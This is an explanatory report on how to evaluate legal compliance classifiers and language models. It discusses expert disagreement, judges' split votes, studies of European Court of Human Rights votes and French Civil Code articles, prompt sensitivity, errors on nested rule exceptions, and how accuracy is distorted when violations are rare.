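| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

About a tenth of the unanimous cases are ambiguous, and nearly half of the split cases are clear cases that somebody mislabeled. So accuracy on the unanimous cases would be a usable approximation of accuracy on clear cases, but accuracy on the split cases would be a poor measure of accuracy on ambiguous cases.

The unanimous group contains so few ambiguous cases only because most of the test cases are clear. If 200 cases were clear and 800 ambiguous, the panel would agree on about 172 clear cases and 296 ambiguous ones, so most of the cases sorted as clear would be ambiguous.

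A bigger panel mistakes fewer ambiguous cases for clear ones but more clear cases for ambiguous ones. With the original 800 clear cases, five experts would be unanimous on only 34 of the ambiguous cases, down from 74. But they would split on 181 clear cases, up from 114, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who makes a mistake. Accepting a case as clear when at least four of the five agree would cut those 181 to 18, but it would also accept 112 ambiguous cases as clear.

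All of this assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently, but lawyers who trained together or work for the same firm may share a misreading. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way, so they are perfectly consistent. Adding a third judge who decides every case correctly makes the court less consistent but more accurate.

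Reading the experts' reasons can often show whether a disagreement is a slip or a real dispute, which counting labels can't do. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports one classification that divides the causes of disagreement into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) adds the annotation guidelines as another cause. In that project, an arbiter with a legal background reviewed every disagreement.

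An arbiter who can see which provision each expert relied on will notice if one of them missed the profiling exception. That expert would probably change their mind once shown it, so the case is clear. The arbiter has much better reason to call a case ambiguous if two lawyers still disagree about the recruiter after reading each other's arguments.

Disputes over labels should be settled by someone who did not label the cases in question. In *ANNOTARES*, the lead author labelled the whole dataset, and five other annotators labelled parts of it. Where disputes remained, the final label followed the lead author in 12.7% of instances and the other annotator in 2.9%. The project settled those disputes by relying on the lead author's deeper understanding of the task, so we can't tell from the figures how many had two defensible answers, though the gap might mean that the other annotators made more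 mistakes.

### Judges' votes

Appeal judges often sit in panels and may dissent, so many appeal judgments record how several experts voted. A split vote shows that trained judges reached different answers. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence that a case was clear, because the judges on a panel do not work independently and a judge who disagrees may still join the majority. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) call this reluctance to dissent "dissent aversion" and report that dissents in the US federal courts of appeals were rarer where caseloads were heavier. Some unanimous judgments may therefore reflect the court's workload more than the clarity of the law.

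Votes also don't distinguish ambiguous cases from judicial mistakes. Fischman gives the example of two US Supreme Court justices in the 2000 to 2009 terms. Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. These rates imply that they disagreed in at least 33% of cases, the minimum if Ginsburg joined every one of Thomas's liberal votes. They could have disagreed in as many as 91% if they never cast a liberal vote in the same case.

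Suppose the two justices' true disagreement rate was 33%. If all the disputed cases were ambiguous, it is possible that neither justice made a mistake. If they were all clear, one justice was wrong each time, and the two had an average error rate of at least 16.5%. If 20% of all cases were both disputed and ambiguous, the minimum falls to 6.5%. The voting rates are consistent with all three possibilities. Fischman shows that such data can rule out some combinations, such as no ambiguous cases and no errors, but cannot determine either the share of ambiguous cases or the error rate on its own.

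### The model's own confidence

Treating a classifier's confident answers as the clear cases is circular, because it sorts the cases by the behaviour of the program under test. Suppose a classifier gives wrong answers, with 55% confidence, on clear cases that depend on the profiling exception. Sorting by confidence would move these cases to the ambiguous stratum, where errors look excusable, and the classifier's apparent accuracy on clear cases would rise. Because a second classifier would be less confident on different cases, it would have a different clear stratum, and the two scores could not be compared.

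Sorting cases by another model's confidence avoids the circularity of using the tested classifier's own. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may be uncertain about the same cases. The sorting also depends on which model the evaluator picks. In the *ContextLens* experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash found an average of 7.5 unknown factors per GDPR case, while Llama 3.1 8B found 4.9.

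Confidence can still be informative when the aim is to study the cases rather than grade the model. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* to measure how predictable lawsuits are, and their results bear on how many cases are clear.

### How many cases are clear

Legal scholars usually call clear cases "easy" and ambiguous ones "hard". Lera and colleagues collected 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in federal and state courts across 12 US states. After each filing in a case, their model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the record up to that point and the outcomes of earlier cases. They trained it on the oldest 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

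The model was right 61% of the time, while always predicting a settlement would have been right 45% of the time. When the model assigned a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it assigned a probability that high for only about one document in twenty.

Lera and colleagues treat this twentieth as a lower bound on the share of easy cases, because their model's uncertainty comes from both unsettled law and facts missing from the court record. Even that bound is unreliable, since an outcome can be predictable without being legally clear. For example, a company that sues a customer who has no lawyer may win because the customer never replies, even if the customer had a good defence.

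Judges put the share of easy cases far higher, and many say that only about 10% of their cases are hard. Votes in labour and environmental appeals at the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. are consistent with that claim, because a court with 90% easy cases and clear errors in 1% of decisions could have produced them. But judges in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, disagree so often in asylum appeals that many of the cases must be hard, many of the decisions must be clear errors, or both.

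An economic model that George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984 implies that trials contain a disproportionate number of ambiguous cases. In the model, a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' forecasts of the award differ by more than they would together save by settling. Suppose a claim is worth €100,000 and a trial would cost each side €10,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff will accept anything above €80,000 and the defendant will pay up to €100,000, so they can settle. If the plaintiff expects a 70% chance and the defendant 40%, the plaintiff wants at least €60,000 and the defendant will pay at most €50,000, so they go to trial. Forecasts are more likely to diverge like this when the law is unclear.

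The data from Lera and colleagues fit only part of this account. About a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third at the highest uncertainty. The researchers suggest that defendants who are sure to lose may not contest the claim, and that courts may dismiss hopeless claims before there is anything to bargain over. They also note that the measure produces some of the pattern, because nearly certain forecasts usually predict a win or a loss.

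Many clear compliance questions never become lawsuits. A firm that learns a clause is plainly unlawful can rewrite it, and a plainly lawful clause gives people little reason to sue. The mix of clear and ambiguous cases also varies by area of law. In the civil litigation data, tort claims, such as those for personal injury, were the most predictable, and business, intellectual property and property disputes were the least.

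Neither 5% nor 90% can therefore be used as the share of clear cases in a compliance office. A firm that needs the figure has to sort a random sample of its own cases, and any sorting errors will carry over into the estimate. In the example with three experts, the panel was unanimous on 76% of cases, while 80% were clear. The two figures are close only because the 74 ambiguous cases on which the panel agreed offset most of the 114 clear cases on which it disagreed.

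## Accuracy where judges or experts disagree

Two studies have sorted legal cases by whether trained lawyers agreed on them and then scored classifiers on each group. One uses judges' votes at the European Court of Human Rights, and the other uses labels from experts in French civil law. Both tasks resemble compliance checking, because the classifier takes a text and a legal rule and outputs yes or no, but neither study tests a commercial compliance tool. Both studies conclude that classifiers do worse where lawyers disagree, but in the French study the main classifier was more accurate on the disputed cases, for a reason that can distort any comparison of this kind.

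### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

People who complain to the European Court of Human Rights name the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that they say a state has violated, and the judges vote on each article. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) collected the votes for about 11,000 cases and ten articles. This gave 17,604 pairs of a case and an article named in the complaint, and the judges split on about 7% of them.

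The classifier was LegalBERT (2020), a language model trained on legal text. It is tiny by today's standards, so the results are of historical interest. The researchers trained it further on cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. Given the facts of a case and the list of alleged violations, it predicted which of them the Court had found.

Xu and colleagues calculated F1 for each article using only the complaints under that article, with violations as the positive class. This is stricter than most tests on these cases, which also count articles that nobody complained about, where "no violation" is an easy answer. The final score is the average across articles, so a rare article counts as much as a common one. The table gives averages over three training runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

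| | Unanimous | Split vote | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-article pairs | 1,463 | 112 | 1,575 |
| F1 | 69.3 | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| Calibration error | 23.3 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Calibration error after temperature scaling | 3.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Distance from the judges' votes | 25.1 | 41.0 | 26.2 |
| Distance from the votes after temperature scaling | 37.2 | 28.3 | 36.6 |

F1 was almost 16 points lower on split votes than on unanimous ones, but overall F1 was only 1.3 points below the unanimous score because split votes made up just 7% of the test. Unlike overall accuracy, overall F1 is not exactly a weighted average of the two groups' scores, but a group this small has a similar effect on both measures.

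The drop is probably real, despite the small sample of 112 pairs. BERT (2018), a similar model without the legal training, fell from 66.2 to 43.8 on the same test. On an earlier set of cases, with 135 split votes, LegalBERT fell from 71.1 to 42.2. The size of the drop is much less certain because the 112 pairs are spread over ten articles, so some of the F1 scores in the average must be based on only a few cases.

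The researchers also measured how much the facts of a case helped the model. They trained a second copy without the facts, so that it could learn only how common each answer was, and compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to the Court's actual decision. On unanimous pairs, reading the facts multiplied that probability by about 1.7 on average (0.77 bits). On split votes, reading the facts slightly lowered the probability, multiplying it by about 0.9 on average (−0.12 bits).

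Among the split votes, the model's difficulty score had almost no relationship to how evenly the judges divided, such as 4–3 rather than 6–1. The correlation was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This may be partly because the votes varied so little. In about 60% of the split votes in the Court's seven-judge chambers, only one judge dissented.

A lone dissent is also weak evidence that the law was unclear. Earlier research found that judges from the accused state dissent more often than their colleagues when the Court finds a violation. Some split decisions may therefore be clear cases in which one judge sided with their own state, and some ambiguous cases may have ended in unanimous decisions because judges were reluctant to dissent. Such mixing usually makes two groups look more alike than they are.

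Xu and colleagues also studied why the judges split. Disagreement was slightly lower in the Court's "key cases" than in other cases, although the researchers had expected it to be higher because key cases often raise new legal questions. Votes divided more evenly when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group. The researchers conclude that the judges disagreed mainly about how the facts fitted the rule, as the two lawyers did in the recruiter example.

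### Confidence on split votes

The calibration error in the table compares the model's confidence with how often it was right. The researchers grouped predictions by confidence, measured the gap in each group, and averaged the gaps. If a model is 90% confident in 50 predictions and gets 35 of them (70%) right, the gap for that group is 20 points. LegalBERT's average gap was about 23 points on unanimous pairs and 30 on split votes.

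Temperature scaling is a simple repair that divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which here pulled all the probabilities towards 50%. It doesn't change the model's answers, so F1 stays the same. The overall calibration error fell from 23.8 to 3.0, but on split votes it was still 8.0. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would trust the model's confidence too much in the disputed cases.

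The last two rows of the table compare the model's probabilities with the judges' votes. If four of seven judges (57%) found a violation and the model gave a violation a probability of 90%, the distance is 33 percentage points. Temperature scaling pulled every probability towards the middle, which, as expected, brought the model closer to the votes on split cases and took it further away on unanimous ones. Xu and colleagues do not count this as an improvement. Training the model on the vote shares barely helped on split votes.

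### Unnamed articles in French judgments

French courts often apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* tests whether a program can detect this. The program takes a short passage from a judgment and the text of an article, and predicts whether the court applied that article in the passage.

The researchers started with 40,566 possible matches between passages and articles, all from first-instance civil courts. OpenAI's o3 (2025) labelled 4,206 of them "yes", and one of the researchers chose 1,015 of those for the test. Two experts labelled every pair, and a third decided the 339 on which they disagreed. The final labels were "yes" for 450 pairs and "no" for 565. Every "no" pair in the test is therefore one that o3 had wrongly labelled "yes". When the same experts labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, all 100 were "no", so the test leaves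 out the easy "no" pairs that would dominate real use.

Two of the classifier's errors show why the researchers wanted to separate the groups. A good lawyer might have made the first error but would be unlikely to make the second. In the first passage, a court called the copy of a loan offer only "a beginning of proof in writing", a concept from Article 1361. One expert thought the court was applying the article, but the other two thought it was not, because consumer credit has its own rules on proof. The classifier labeled the passage "yes" with a score of 0.87. In the second passage, the court was quoting a commercial lease that copied the wording of Article 606 on major repairs. Both experts recognized that the court was reading a contract, not applying the Code, but the classifier again labeled the passage "yes", with a score of 0.80.

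The main classifier combined four language models: JuriBERT (2021), CamemBERTav2 (2024), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and SaulLM-7B (2024). Its accuracy was 77% and its F1 was 0.70. Among the pairs labelled "no", it wrongly classified as "yes" 8.4% of those the experts had agreed on and 14.3% of those they had disputed. Seven of the nine simpler classifiers in the study also had significantly more false alarms on disputed pairs. Differences in passage length or in the words shared with the article did not explain the gap.

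The paper also reports that two-thirds of the main classifier's false alarms fell on the disputed third of the test. This makes the effect look larger than it is, because only "no" pairs can produce false alarms, and 314 of the 565 "no" pairs (56%) were disputed. If disagreement had made no difference, 56% of the false alarms would still have fallen on disputed pairs, compared with the actual 68%.

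### Why accuracy was higher on the disputed pairs

The third expert answered "no" to 314 of the 339 disputed pairs, or 92.6%. Among the pairs on which the first two experts agreed, only 37% were "no". The two groups therefore differ greatly in their mix of answers, as well as in whether the first two experts agreed. The table below combines the false alarms by group from the paper's main text with the missed positives by group from an appendix.

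| | Agreed pairs | Disputed pairs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "no" | 251 | 314 | 565 |
| Wrongly answered "yes" | 21 (8.4%) | 45 (14.3%) | 66 (11.7%) |
| Labelled "yes" | 425 | 25 | 450 |
| Wrongly answered "no" | 161 (37.9%) | 11 (44.0%) | 172 (38.2%) |
| Total errors | 182 of 676 | 56 of 339 | 238 of 1,015 |
| Accuracy | 73.1% | 83.5% | 76.6% |

The accuracy figures for the two groups are calculated from these counts and do not appear in the paper. The counts add up to the paper's totals for the whole test, and the overall accuracy matches its rounded 77%.

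The classifier made both kinds of error more often on disputed pairs, yet it was 10 points more accurate on them overall. This is another case of Simpson's paradox. The classifier tended to answer "no", so it missed 38% of the "yes" pairs but raised false alarms on only 12% of the "no" pairs. Almost all the disputed pairs were "no" pairs, which it classified more accurately.

A program that answered "no" to everything would do even better on the disputed pairs, with 92.6%, but would score only 37.1% on the agreed ones. A program that always answered "yes" would do very badly on the disputed pairs. The researchers also tested ten language models without training them on the task, and one of them, Command-R-35B (2024), answered "yes" to 96% of all pairs. It can therefore have been right on at most about a fifth of the disputed pairs, and must have been right on more than half of the agreed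 ones. Which group looks harder depends heavily on whether the classifier tends to answer "yes" or "no".

Isolating the effect of disagreement requires comparing "no" pairs with "no" pairs and "yes" pairs with "yes" pairs. On this comparison, disagreement raises the false alarm rate by about 6 percentage points. The rate of missed positives is also about 6 points higher, but with only 25 disputed "yes" pairs this could easily be chance. If both groups were half "yes" and half "no", accuracy would be 76.9% on agreed pairs and 70.8% on disputed ones. These results support a weaker version of the title's claim, since the classifier did somewhat worse where experts disagreed but also failed often where they agreed. Three-quarters of its errors were on agreed pairs, and most of those were articles that both experts had recognised and the classifier had missed.

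F1 exaggerates the difference in the other direction. Calculated from the same counts, it is 0.74 on agreed pairs and 0.33 on disputed ones. F1 depends on precision, which falls when positives are rarer, even if the classifier distinguishes the two answers equally well. If the disputed pairs had the same proportion of positives as the agreed pairs, and the classifier's error rates on them stayed the same, F1 would be 0.68, so most of the drop comes from the difference in proportions.

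The mix of labels may also explain the study's calibration result. The researchers report a calibration error of 0.15 on agreed pairs and 0.30 on disputed ones, and conclude that the classifier stays confident when it is wrong. But their appendix shows that this error compares the predicted probability of a "yes" with the actual share of "yes" labels. A program that ignored the text and gave every pair a 44% chance of being a "yes", the share in the whole test, would be perfectly calibrated overall. Yet it would be off by 0.19 on the agreed pairs, 63% of which are "yes", and by 0.37 on the disputed pairs, 7% of which are "yes". Its error would also nearly double on disputed pairs, even though it can't tell a hard pair from an easy one.

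The classifier's scores are still not safe to use. Among pairs with a score between 0.8 and 0.9, 98% of the agreed pairs were "yes", compared with 38% of the disputed ones. A lawyer who sees a score of 0.85 usually doesn't know whether the pair is agreed or disputed. This gap may exist because the third expert nearly always said "no", in which case an expert who read the Code more broadly would have changed both the labels and the calibration.

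### The same problem in other tests

The same doubt applies to the split-vote study. If violations were rarer among the split votes than among the unanimous ones, F1 would be lower on the split votes for that reason alone. Xu and colleagues do not report separate error rates for violations and non-violations, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the 16-point drop this explains. Their measure of how much the facts helped is less affected, because it compares the model with a copy that already accounts for how common each answer is. The split votes were also harder by that measure, so the drop is probably real, but 16 points is not a reliable estimate of the effect of ambiguity.

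Newer models can also be more accurate when one answer is correct than when the other is. *Judge AI* (2026) had language models decide appeals in which precedent favoured either upholding or reversing the lower court's decision. The newer models almost always upheld the decision when precedent favoured that, but were less consistent when it favoured reversal. Real appeal courts uphold most decisions, and the researchers suggest that the models may have learned this tendency from legal text. If the contested appeals in a test were also the ones that called for reversal, such a model's weakness on reversals would look like a weakness on contested law.

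The mix of correct answers in a test set can even determine which model scores higher. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models judged whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. On 93 contracts, Sonnet scored 84.7% and Terra 80.0%. When the three answers counted equally, Terra scored 81.2% and Sonnet 80.6%. Only 13 of the contracts contradicted the statement, so those 13 accounted for a third of the score under equal weighting.

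Rare categories can also be hard to classify. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* trained models to recognise types of argument in court decisions. The two types on which annotators agreed least were among those the models handled worst, which fits the idea that disagreement makes a task harder. But the models also did badly on arguments from a law's history, which appeared in only 58 paragraphs and so gave them little to learn from. Legal experts reviewed the models' errors on that type and on arguments from practical consequences, one of the two types with the least agreement, and judged about half of the errors reasonable.

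Evaluators can deal with much of this by reporting false alarms and missed violations separately for each stratum. They should also report the number of cases behind each figure, because strict sorting can leave very few, as with the 25 disputed "yes" pairs. An evaluator who needs a single accuracy figure per stratum should weight the two answers the same way in every stratum.

### Contested wording and the phrasing of the question

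The classifiers discussed so far gave one answer per case, but a language model's answer may also vary with how the user asks. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 138 invented insurance claims that depend on the ordinary meaning of a term. In one example, based on a real American lawsuit, a contractor whose insurance covers "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a family's garden, and the daughter gets hurt on it. The question is whether the insurance covers the claim.

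The researchers asked 15 models about each claim in nine ways, without changing the facts or the policy wording. They asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and then swapped the order to "no or yes". They also asked whether the policyholder was not covered. They asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement that the policyholder was covered, or was not covered. Finally, they offered the two verdicts as options A and B, in both orders.

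The model reached the same verdict all nine times in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a claim. The researchers deliberately used mostly models that were small or had little training beyond predicting text. Some American judges and scholars have argued that language models are a good guide to ordinary meaning because they are trained on so much ordinary text, and the researchers wanted to test whether this training alone was enough. The most capable model was GPT-4 (2023).

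Giving the same answer to all nine wordings is a demanding standard. A milder measure, which can be calculated from the published counts, is how often a model's answers differed from its most common verdict on the same claim. Across all the models, 32% of answers did. For GPT-4 the figure was 18%, and at least seven of its nine answers agreed on 125 of the 138 claims. That is still a lot of variation for a tool meant to settle disputes. A company could keep rephrasing the question until it got the verdict it wanted, which the researchers call "prompt shopping".

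Some of the instability comes from the form of the question and has little to do with insurance or the meaning of words. A model that says "yes" to everything will find a policyholder covered when asked "Is John covered?" and not covered when asked "Is John not covered?". Llama 3.2 1B (2024) found the policyholder covered in all 138 claims when asked the plain question, so its answers probably did not depend on the claims at all. Four of the nine wordings produced two-thirds of the deviating answers, and three of those four asked the model to disagree with something or to agree with a negative. The researchers admit that one of these, which combines "disagree" with "not", is confusing for people as well. Even without those four wordings, the models were fully consistent on only a third of the items.

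Purushothama and colleagues also had answers from more than 1,300 people on the same claims, about 30 per claim. GPT-4 came closest to these answers. With the plain question and the best possible cut-off for its scores, it matched the majority on 83% of the claims, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". One of its worst misses involved a policy that covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". An artist had filled a bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

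The consistency counts pool all 138 claims, whether or not people agreed on them, so they show that phrasing matters but not that it matters more where the wording is contested. *Traditional and Computational Canons* comes closer to testing that, using disputes over ordinary meaning from real American cases. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of its items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. The article draws a much more favourable conclusion from such figures than they do, finding that leading models predict what most people think a text means about as well as judges do when they rely on dictionaries and the traditional rules of interpretation. The two studies report similar numbers but disagree about whether an error rate of one in five or six is acceptable when judges are no better.

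Researchers also disagree about what to measure. In an earlier experiment, Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the models' probabilities varied widely. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that what matters in law is how often the verdict flips. The objection is fair, because a move from 48% to 52% changes who wins, while a larger move from 70% to 95% does not. Purushothama and colleagues count verdicts, so the objection does not apply to their main result.

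Language models can give different answers to the same legal question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions from real cases, each giving the facts and both parties' arguments and asking who should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 (all 2024) sometimes changed their answer when given exactly the same text again, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers.

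Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, though to varying degrees. In a follow-up to the insurance study, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 (2025) was fairly robust to rephrasing when it reasoned before answering. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote the scenarios in an established set of legal tests, first in a layperson's calm words and then in the words of someone in distress. The rewording barely affected some of the three leading models tested, but it did affect others. An accuracy figure from one wording can therefore be representative for one model but high by chance for another, and the only way to find out is to repeat the test with several wordings.

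Changing the model can matter as much as changing the question. *DRIP-R* (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5, customer requests that fell under ambiguous shop policies. In 82.4% of the scenarios, some but not all of the models agreed on the outcome. Other models avoid deciding when the test allows it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) showed models a court's opinion together with a judge's dissent, and allowed the answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". When a model and a human annotator disagreed, it was usually because the model chose that answer and the annotator took a side. A yes-or-no test would have forced the models to guess in those cases.

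A model can give consistent answers that people don't share. Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 tracked human judgments poorly even when rephrasing no longer changed its verdict. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' typical answers were often close to the human ones, but varied less than people's did. If a compliance officer asks such a model the same question ten times and always gets the same answer, this shows that the model is consistent, but ten people might have split six to four on that question.

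## Errors on clear cases and the test sets that miss them

A model can also be consistently wrong on a clear case. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) seven questions ten times each in March 2026, and all 70 answers were wrong. Each question had one right answer, which followed from the rules supplied with it.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Their study tests whether language models can tell if an applicant or an insurance claim qualifies under a set of rules, which takes the same kind of reasoning as a compliance check. The 225 scenarios cover four rule sets. Two set out requirements for British citizenship. The researchers wrote the other two, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an insurance policy modelled on clauses from the London market. A formal version of each rule set determines the reference labels, so the scenarios are meant to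 be clear cases. The models all date from 2025 or 2026.

| Rule set | Scenarios | Accuracy in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of life in the UK | 56 | All four models tested: 100% |
| English language | 43 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4: 100%; GPT-5-mini: 97.7%; GPT-5-nano: 48.8% |
| Spacecraft crews | 68 | GPT-5.4: 100%; Sonnet 4.6: 91.2%; Opus 4.6: 89.7%; GPT-5-mini: 75.0% |
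| Construction insurance | 58 | GPT-5.4: 96.6%; GPT-4.1-mini: 79.3% |

In the first two sets, people can qualify by any of several routes, and the stronger models made no errors on them. The rules in the last two have exceptions to their exceptions. The spacecraft law, for example, requires "flight readiness", meaning at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Pilots with at least 1,000 hours are always exempt.

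Take an applicant aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no licence.

1. The applicant has enough hours but no licence, and so fails the basic requirement.
2. The age exemption starts at 60, so it does not apply.
3. An orbital mission cancels only the age exemption, so the type of mission makes no difference here.
4. The applicant has exactly the 1,000 hours needed for the veterans' exemption, and so qualifies without a licence.

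Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 accepted the applicant each time. Under the whole chain, an applicant qualifies with 500 hours and a licence, with 1,000 hours, or at age 60 if the mission is not orbital. Opus 4.6 also rejected a 60-year-old with a licence and 999 hours who applied for an orbital mission. The age exemption doesn't cover orbital missions, and the applicant is one hour short of the veterans' exemption, but needs neither because 999 hours and a licence meet the basic requirement.

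Simpson and colleagues describe two error patterns. In "exemption anchoring", a model finds that the applicant has failed the main route and then gives too little weight to the others. In "exception chain collapse", it mixes up which exception cancels which, for instance by treating the veterans' exemption as if it depended on age. Both patterns describe the models' answers, since the researchers did not examine what happened inside the models. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) separately supports the general finding. On a test of 2,290 legal provisions, models did much worse on nested exceptions than on simple rules, even after the researchers controlled for text length. The models often gave a plausible decision that skipped an exception.

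In every error in the March tests, the models rejected people or claims that qualified. In a compliance check, these would be false alarms. The researchers then prompted Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrong rejections on the spacecraft scenarios fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 applicants who did not qualify, including some with 499 hours or an expired medical certificate. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.7%. In a compliance check, these wrong acceptances would be missed violations, which usually do more harm than false alarms.

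In April 2026 the researchers repeated the original test. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right (98.5%), up from 61 (89.7%) a month earlier, although its name and the prompt had not changed and Anthropic had announced no new version. Sonnet 4.6 slipped from 62 to 60. The newer Opus 4.7 got all 68 right. Simpson and colleagues conclude that providers change their models without notice. Chance is unlikely to explain Opus 4.6's improvement, given the 70 wrong answers in a row, but a difference in the testing is harder to rule out. An earlier version of the testing program had cut off some of GPT-5.3's replies and counted them as errors, which made its accuracy on 11 insurance scenarios appear to be 27% when it was 64%.

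### The rule engine and its makers

All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the rule engine they compare with the language models, so they have a commercial interest in the results. The engine uses a language model to turn a law into formal rules, which conventional software then applies. It scored 225 out of 225, but the reference labels come from the same formal rules that it executes, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The authors also wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed, which makes 89.7% a poor estimate of accuracy in ordinary work. In their favour, they published the scenarios and code, withdrew an earlier finding that they could not reproduce, and reported the April results even though these weakened their case for the engine.

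Some of the labels may also be open to dispute. For the April tests, the researchers added 20 harder insurance scenarios and ran them on four model configurations. Three configurations failed the same scenario, which concerned a £200 million building project and damage that builders had caused in order to reach a faulty part. The policy restores cover for such damage on projects of £100 million or more, but on the researchers' reading an earlier condition had already excluded the claim. The author who wrote the insurance labels is not a lawyer, and no insurance specialist checked them. When models from two companies give the same answer and it contradicts such a label, a specialist might agree with the models, in which case the scenario would not be a clear case.

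The comparison is fairer on LegalBench, a public collection of 162 legal tasks labelled by other people. Sonnet 4.6 read each case and extracted the facts, and the engine applied the rule. The authors chose three tasks because their rules have several parts, such as the American rule on hearsay evidence. On 99 cases from these tasks, the engine got 96 right, compared with 89 for GPT-5.4, 88 for Opus 4.7 and 75 for Sonnet 4.6 without the engine, though the authors had seen these cases while tuning the engine. On six tasks chosen at random, most of which depend on a single clause, its lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant. Applying the rule with conventional software therefore probably prevents some errors on clear cases, mainly where a rule has many parts.

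A simpler source of error in the same tests was the use of worked examples in the prompt. When asked whether a contract clause was a promise not to sue, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses if the prompt included examples. On the half of the clauses kept for the final test, its accuracy was 53.9% with the examples and 92.9% without them.

### When violations are rare

Accuracy hides missed violations most when violations are rare, as they are in most compliance work. If 20 of a firm's 1,000 cases (2%) are violations, a program that always answers "compliant" is 98% accurate and catches none. A useful classifier might catch 18 of the 20 but wrongly flag 49 of the 980 compliant cases (5%). It would be right on 949 cases, so its accuracy would be lower, at 94.9%.

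On a test in which half the cases are violations, the useful classifier would score 92.5% and the program that always says "compliant" would score 50%. These scores rank the two correctly, but lawyers relying on this test would underestimate how many false alarms they would have to review. About 95% of the classifier's flags would be correct on the balanced test, compared with 18 out of 67, or 27%, at the firm.

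If about 2% of a firm's cases are violations, a random sample of 200 would contain about four, too few for a useful estimate of recall. Evaluators therefore have to write extra violations or search for them, and these may be much easier to recognise than the ones a firm would miss.

### Blunt violations

In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (October 2026), Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault tested their program, ComplianceAgent, on such a set of invented cases, made up of ten violations and five compliant texts. The program uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) to score a text from 0 to 1 for compliance with 13 documents relevant to Quebec, which range from the United Nations Charter to a city's planning by-law. It flags any text that scores 0.80 or less. It classified all 15 texts correctly.

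A language model wrote the texts as statements by imaginary governments, and the two researchers labelled them. Most people could label some of them correctly without reading any law. In one violation, a government bans all exports of medicine to a country called Vostaria, including essential medicines for civilians. In one compliant text, a government promises to cut its emissions under the Paris Agreement and invites independent checks.

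No violation scored above 0.05, and no compliant text scored below 0.88, even when the researchers scored some texts five times. The instructions describe what a score of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 should mean, but the model never gave a score near those values. Every threshold the researchers tried from 0.05 to 0.85 produced the same perfect result, so the test can't show whether 0.80 is a sensible threshold.

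ComplianceAgent also does not look up the relevant law before scoring a text. It gives the model the same short summary of three legal passages for every text, whether it is about medicine or emissions. The researchers did not test the model without the summary, and they acknowledge that it may have recognised the violations without help from the legal documents. They also point out that the model's true accuracy could be as low as about 80%, according to their Wilson interval, even though it got 15 out of 15 answers correct. That range applies only to texts as blunt as the ones tested.

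### Skipped cases

A high figure can also come from leaving out the doubtful cases, as in *RTI-Bench* (Bose, 2026). This dataset contains decisions by India's Central Information Commission, which hears appeals from people who were refused information by a public body. A program labels the outcome of each decision by searching for typical phrases, without a language model.

To check the labels, Bose read 50 randomly chosen decisions. Seven seemed too ambiguous to judge, and the label was right in 41 of the other 43, which gives the 95.3% in the paper. The paper presents this figure as an estimate for the labels in general, but it covers only clear cases. Including the seven skipped decisions would put the accuracy between 82% (41 of 50, if all seven labels were wrong) and 96% (48 of 50, if all were right). The sample also left out decisions to which the program had assigned no outcome, which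 made up about 11% of the part of the dataset Bose sampled from.

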